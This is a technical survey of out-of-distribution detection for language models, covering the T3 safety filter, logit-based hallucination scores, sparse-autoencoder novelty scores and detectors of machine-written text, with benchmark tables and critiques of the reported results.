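| Laplace approximation | A trained network and an estimate of curvature | Extra memory, which can be large | Inputs that depend on poorly constrained weights | Inputs on which the prior leaves little uncertainty |
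| SNGP | Labelled ID texts and a modified network | Changes to training, then one pass | Unsupported requests to an assistant | Differences that its measure of distance ignores |

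## What counts as in-distribution for a general-purpose model

A film-review classifier or a banking assistant has a dataset that defines its task, but a general-purpose chatbot does not. Developers train the chatbot on much of the public web and then on many kinds of conversation, and people use it to write code, plan holidays or ask about the capital of Mongolia. The question about Mongolia was out-of-distribution (OOD) for the film-review classifier but is ordinary for a chatbot.

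The pretraining data is a poor substitute for a task dataset because it is often secret and so varied that few inputs clearly fall outside it. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, note that truly OOD data is hard to define for models trained this way. To get a clean test, they trained a small GPT-2 on simple stories without spelling mistakes, so that misspelt stories were certain to be new to it. *OODBench* (2026) describes the same problem for models that take both images and text. Their training data has no fixed list of categories, so holding some out does not give a reliable test. The inputs also change over time. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the conditions a deployed language model operates in include its users' goals and ways of interacting, and depend partly on the model's own behaviour.

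Researchers therefore choose a reference distribution for recent detectors to suit a particular purpose, and that choice determines which texts each detector flags. For example, if someone uses a chatbot to draft an abusive message, a detector that uses harmless requests as its reference might flag the message as out-of-distribution, while one that uses machine-written text should classify it as in-distribution.

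### Harmless requests as the reference

*Trust The Typical* applies OOD detection to language model safety. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful text, so they can miss kinds of harm that the examples don't cover. The paper's method, T3, learns only from harmless requests and flags whatever differs from them.

The reference set contains about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions for assistants. The main text lists Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant as sources, but the appendix adds HH-RLHF, in which people compared pairs of chatbot replies. The discrepancy matters because the researchers later say that even the preferred replies in HH-RLHF contain a lot of profanity.

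T3 extends the nearest-neighbour distance score in four steps:

1. Three embedding models each turn a prompt into a vector of length 1.
2. Around each reference prompt, T3 draws a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball (precision) and how many balls contain it (density).
3. Around the new prompt, T3 draws a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test. It records whether this ball contains any reference prompt (coverage) and what share of them it contains (recall).
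4. The four measures from three embedding models give 12 numbers. A mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine learns which combinations are typical of harmless prompts and scores the new prompt.

For example, if k is 1 and four reference prompts lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, each ball has a radius of 1. A new prompt at 1.4 falls inside two balls, and one at 10 falls inside none. The third step also depends on the other prompts under test. If the prompt at 10 is tested with a similar one at 10.5, its ball has a radius of 0.5 and contains no reference prompts. If it is tested only with the prompt at 1.4, its ball has a radius of 8.6 and contains the reference prompts at 2 and 3. T3 may therefore detect a hundred similar attacks more easily than a single attack among ordinary requests.

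This dependence could considerably affect the published results. Removing recall and coverage raised FPR95 from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. Running T3 inside a text-generation system in batches of 32 added 1.5% to 6% to the running time, but that test did not measure accuracy.

The table compares T3, using the support vector machine, with PolyGuard, a model that developers trained to recognise harmful text. All figures are percentages.

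| Harmful texts | AUROC, T3 | FPR95, T3 | AUROC, PolyGuard | FPR95, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (social media posts) | 99.4 | 2.0 | 78.3 | 53.2 |
| Davidson (hateful and offensive posts) | 99.1 | 3.5 | 87.9 | 22.2 |
| Civil Comments | 96.8 | 17.2 | 79.0 | 54.5 |
| AdvBench | 95.8 | 17.3 | 86.7 | 66.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2 | 45.4 | 79.0 | 72.0 |
| HarmBench | 81.0 | 58.5 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
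| BeaverTails | 60.8 | 87.6 | 80.7 | 72.7 |
| XSTest | 58.0 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 87.1 |

T3 did much better on offensive posts, but it did worse than PolyGuard on BeaverTails and, by AUROC, on XSTest. The paper's introduction overstates T3's lead on these posts. It compares T3's 3.5% on Davidson with 61.7% for "the best baseline", but PolyGuard had 22.2% and Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, had 10.7%.

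The harmful texts in OffensEval come from social media, while the safe texts are instructions to an assistant, so a detector could do well by recognising social media posts rather than harm. Scoring harmless posts from the same source would test this. The same doubt applies to the results on specialised subjects and other languages. T3 had an AUROC of 99.5 on harmful requests about code and about 98 in each of 14 languages. The paper describes no matching sets of harmless requests, so a detector that flagged every request about code would have done just as well on the code test.

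### False alarms on unusual but harmless requests

The paper describes FPR95 as the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. However, its figures fit the usual definition, the share of harmful prompts accepted when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. In one test with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, the reported 22.17% matches 133 of the harmful prompts, but no whole number of safe prompts rounds to that percentage. The threshold therefore fixes the false alarm rate on safe prompts at 5%.

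That test used OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that chatbots often refuse because they sound dangerous. T3 with the support vector machine had an AUROC of 93.4, higher than the 89.1 of LlamaGuard, another specialist safety model. But LlamaGuard accepted fewer harmful prompts at the 95% threshold, 14.8% compared with 25.2% for T3.

For this test, the researchers replaced the general reference set with 3,500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The result shows that T3 can learn to accept a kind of borderline request if the operator supplies examples of it, but not how often T3 would flag such requests when its reference set contains only everyday instructions.

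*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) explains that XSTest includes harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. These prompts could have helped measure how often T3 raises false alarms on such text, but T3 took its safe examples from the general collections, so its XSTest result does not measure this.

### A harmful request in ordinary words

T3 assumes that harmful requests are unusual. But a polite question about how to secretly read a partner's messages is worded much like many harmless questions about phones, and the harm lies in what the person intends to do.

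The assumption can fail badly, as the paper's own baselines show. The Mahalanobis score, applied to the same kind of embeddings, had an AUROC of 27.2 on AdvBench and 25.2 on BeaverTails, so harmful requests were usually closer to the centre of the reference set than harmless ones. T3's additional measures reversed this, but they raised the AUROC on BeaverTails only to 60.8.

The researchers also ran a deliberately difficult test on HH-RLHF, treating the preferred replies as in-distribution (ID) and the rejected replies as OOD. Every method scored about 50. The researchers attribute this to the reference data, since the preferred replies contained the same kinds of toxic content as the rejected ones, and the two sets had a cosine similarity above 0.95.

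To answer the wider objection, the researchers tested T3 on 46 harmful requests that an attack method had disguised as students' questions. With ordinary instructions from Dolly as the reference, T3 had an AUROC of 98.0 and missed two of the 46 at the usual threshold, so a harmless tone does not always make a request look typical. But the researchers did not score harmless questions with the same phrasing, so T3 may have detected the disguise rather than the harm. They accept that the method fails when safe and harmful texts overlap, and recommend combining it with a model that can reason about intent in borderline cases.

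### The model's output layer as the reference

A detector can also estimate whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each step of text generation as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. The paper likens hallucination, in which a language model produces an answer it has no basis for, to a classifier having to label an unknown object.

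They adapt two scores from image classification. Both use $z$, the vector that enters the output layer, and $w_v$, the weights that the layer uses to compute the logit of token $v$. If $\hat c$ is the most likely token and $\mu$ is the average of $z$ over the training data, the first score, NCI, is

$$s_{\text{NCI}}(z) = \cos(w_{\hat c},\, z-\mu)\,\lVert w_{\hat c}\rVert$$

It is high when $z$ points in nearly the same direction as the weights of the chosen token. The second score, fDBD, measures how far $z$ would have to move before another token $c$ overtook the first. With biases $b_v$, this distance is

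$$D(z,c) = \frac{\big|(w_{\hat c}-w_c)^\top z + b_{\hat c}-b_c\big|}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert}$$

The score is the average of $D(z,c)/\lVert z-\mu\rVert$ over the alternative tokens. High values of either score indicate confidence, so an OOD score would use the opposite sign.

Consider two tokens with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), no biases and a mean of zero. If $z$ is (3, 1), NCI is 0.95 and fDBD is 0.45. If $z$ is (3, 2.8), the first token still has the higher logit, but NCI falls to 0.73 and fDBD to 0.03 because the second token's logit is nearly as high.

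A language model differs from an image classifier in three ways that required changes:

- **Training data.** Nobody outside the developer can usually compute $\mu$, and the data is too large to process anyway. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point at which the tokens' logits are most nearly equal. For a model without biases, such as Llama 3.2, this is simply zero.
- **Vocabulary.** A model may have more than 100,000 tokens, most of which are irrelevant at any given step. Averaging over only the $k$ most likely alternatives saves computation and reduces noise. On one dataset, using 1,000 alternatives instead of all of them raised the AUROC from 68.2 to 69.2.
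- **Sampling.** A chatbot often picks its next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the chosen token may not be the most likely one. Averaging the score over the whole answer reduces the effect of such mismatches. The AUROC of fDBD stayed between 68 and 70 at every level of randomness tested.

The table shows how well the scores separated wrong answers from right ones, measured by AUROC, in percent. CSQA tests common sense, and GSM8K and AQuA test mathematics. SelfCheckGPT generates several answers and checks whether they contradict one another.

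| Model and score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | 63.2 | 69.6 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SelfCheckGPT | 64.2 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NCI | 66.1 | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fDBD | 69.2 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, perplexity | 58.4 | 76.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, NCI | 64.5 | 75.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, fDBD | 65.7 | 80.6 | 65.4 |

The new scores beat perplexity in all but one case and added only about 2% to the time per token. Comparing several answers worked less well, probably because correct solutions can reach the same answer in different ways. But an AUROC of 69.2 means a wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than a right one in about three of every ten pairs.

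fDBD's numerator is the gap between two logits, so the score is low whenever two tokens are nearly tied. This can happen because the model hasn't learned the answer or because there are two good ways to phrase it, so these scores do not measure whether a question is unfamiliar. The method is closer to selective generation, where a system predicts the quality of its output, than to detecting a new kind of input.

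### A correct answer to a rare question

A model may answer an unusual question correctly but with low confidence. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly, because they did not group their results by how rare the questions were. They found that their scores' advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and they attribute this to the short answers. An average over a few tokens is less reliable than one over a long chain of reasoning.

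Suresh and colleagues provide clearer evidence, because they made familiar questions unusual without changing the correct answers. They misspelt words in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. With 5% of the words misspelt, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model. Still, a system that declined every misspelt question would have withheld about 86 of the reasoning model's correct answers for every 14 wrong ones it prevented.

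Their detector uses yet another reference, the patterns of activity inside the model. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the model's activations, rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few learned "concepts" with strengths $z_i$. The score is

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, $s$ is the typical reconstruction error and $p_i$ is how often concept $i$ is active in the autoencoder's training data. A concept active 1% of the time adds 4.6 for each unit of strength, and one active half of the time adds nothing. For Llama 3.1, the training data was a collection of chatbot conversations, so "unusual" means unusual for those conversations.

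Suresh and colleagues found that high scores can help choose fine-tuning data as well as reject inputs. When they fine-tuned their small GPT-2 on misspelt stories, the highest-scoring stories improved it more than the lowest-scoring ones.

The opposite error occurs when a falsehood is familiar to the model. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong in the same way, and the wrong answer may have appeared in a model's training text often enough for the model to repeat it confidently. On these questions, NCI had an AUROC of 68.2 and perplexity had an AUROC of 63.8, so confidence was still somewhat informative, but many confident answers were wrong.

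### Machine-written text as the reference

*Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses OOD detection to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The researchers treat machine-written text as ID and human writing as OOD. They reason that a limited number of models produce text with similar statistical patterns, while people write in too many ways for any sample to cover.

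An ordinary classifier has to learn from such a sample. Zeng and colleagues prove that a classifier can come within $\Delta$ of the lowest possible loss on its training data and still exceed the lowest possible loss in the real world by more than

$$0.9\,q_H\,(D+1)\,\Delta$$

Here $q_H$ is the share of texts that people wrote, and $D$ measures how badly the training sample represents human writing. Suppose one style makes up half of all human writing but only 2.5% of the sample. $D$ is then about 9.3, and if half the texts are human, the excess loss is more than 4.6 times as large as in training. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

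They tested three losses with a RoBERTa encoder. DeepSVDD pulls the embeddings $\phi(x_i)$ of machine-written texts towards a fixed centre $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DSVDD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2$$

A text far from the centre is classified as human-written. The second loss, HRN, trains a network to give machine-written texts a high score and penalises sharp changes in the score when the input changes slightly. The third trains a classifier to identify which model wrote a text, and pushes the energy of machine-written texts below one margin and the energy of human texts above another.

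The table compares these losses with an ordinary two-class output layer and with DeTeCtive, an earlier detector based on contrastive training. M4 covers several languages, and RAID includes texts altered to avoid detection.

| Method | DeepFake, AUROC | DeepFake, FPR95 | M4, AUROC | M4, FPR95 | RAID, AUROC | RAID, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class output layer | 89.0 | 75.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 84.5 | 83.5 |
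| DeTeCtive | 95.6 | 16.1 | 93.1 | 52.4 | 85.1 | 74.3 |
| DeepSVDD | 98.3 | 8.9 | 96.4 | 18.2 | 94.7 | 38.3 |
| HRN | 97.0 | 4.4 | 96.4 | 24.9 | 88.1 | 57.5 |
| Energy | 97.6 | 12.3 | 96.2 | 10.7 | 93.6 | 28.3 |

All three losses did better than the two-class layer. The paper also reports large gains over detectors that need no training, but these gains are harder to judge because its text and table give different figures for the same detectors.

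The systems in the table learned from both human and machine-written text. Zeng and colleagues added a contrastive loss that separates the two, and the energy loss also uses human texts. DeepSVDD without the contrastive loss gives the cleanest test of the choice of reference. It had an AUROC of 93.8 and an FPR95 of 33.7% with machine-written text as the reference, compared with 69.6 and 79.1% with human writing. The choice of reference therefore made a large difference, but the low error rates in the table also depended on human examples.

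The class of machine-written text also changes as developers release new models. DeepSVDD had an FPR95 of 10.2% on unfamiliar subjects but 25.8% on texts from models absent from its training data. It separated GPT-4o's output from human text perfectly in one test on news, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer models.

In this setting, the detector classifies unusual text as human-written, so people who write in a conventional style are most at risk of a false accusation. A standard cover letter may lie close to the centre of the machine-written text even if a person wrote every word. Zeng and colleagues ask users not to make decisions on the detector's result alone, especially in academia.
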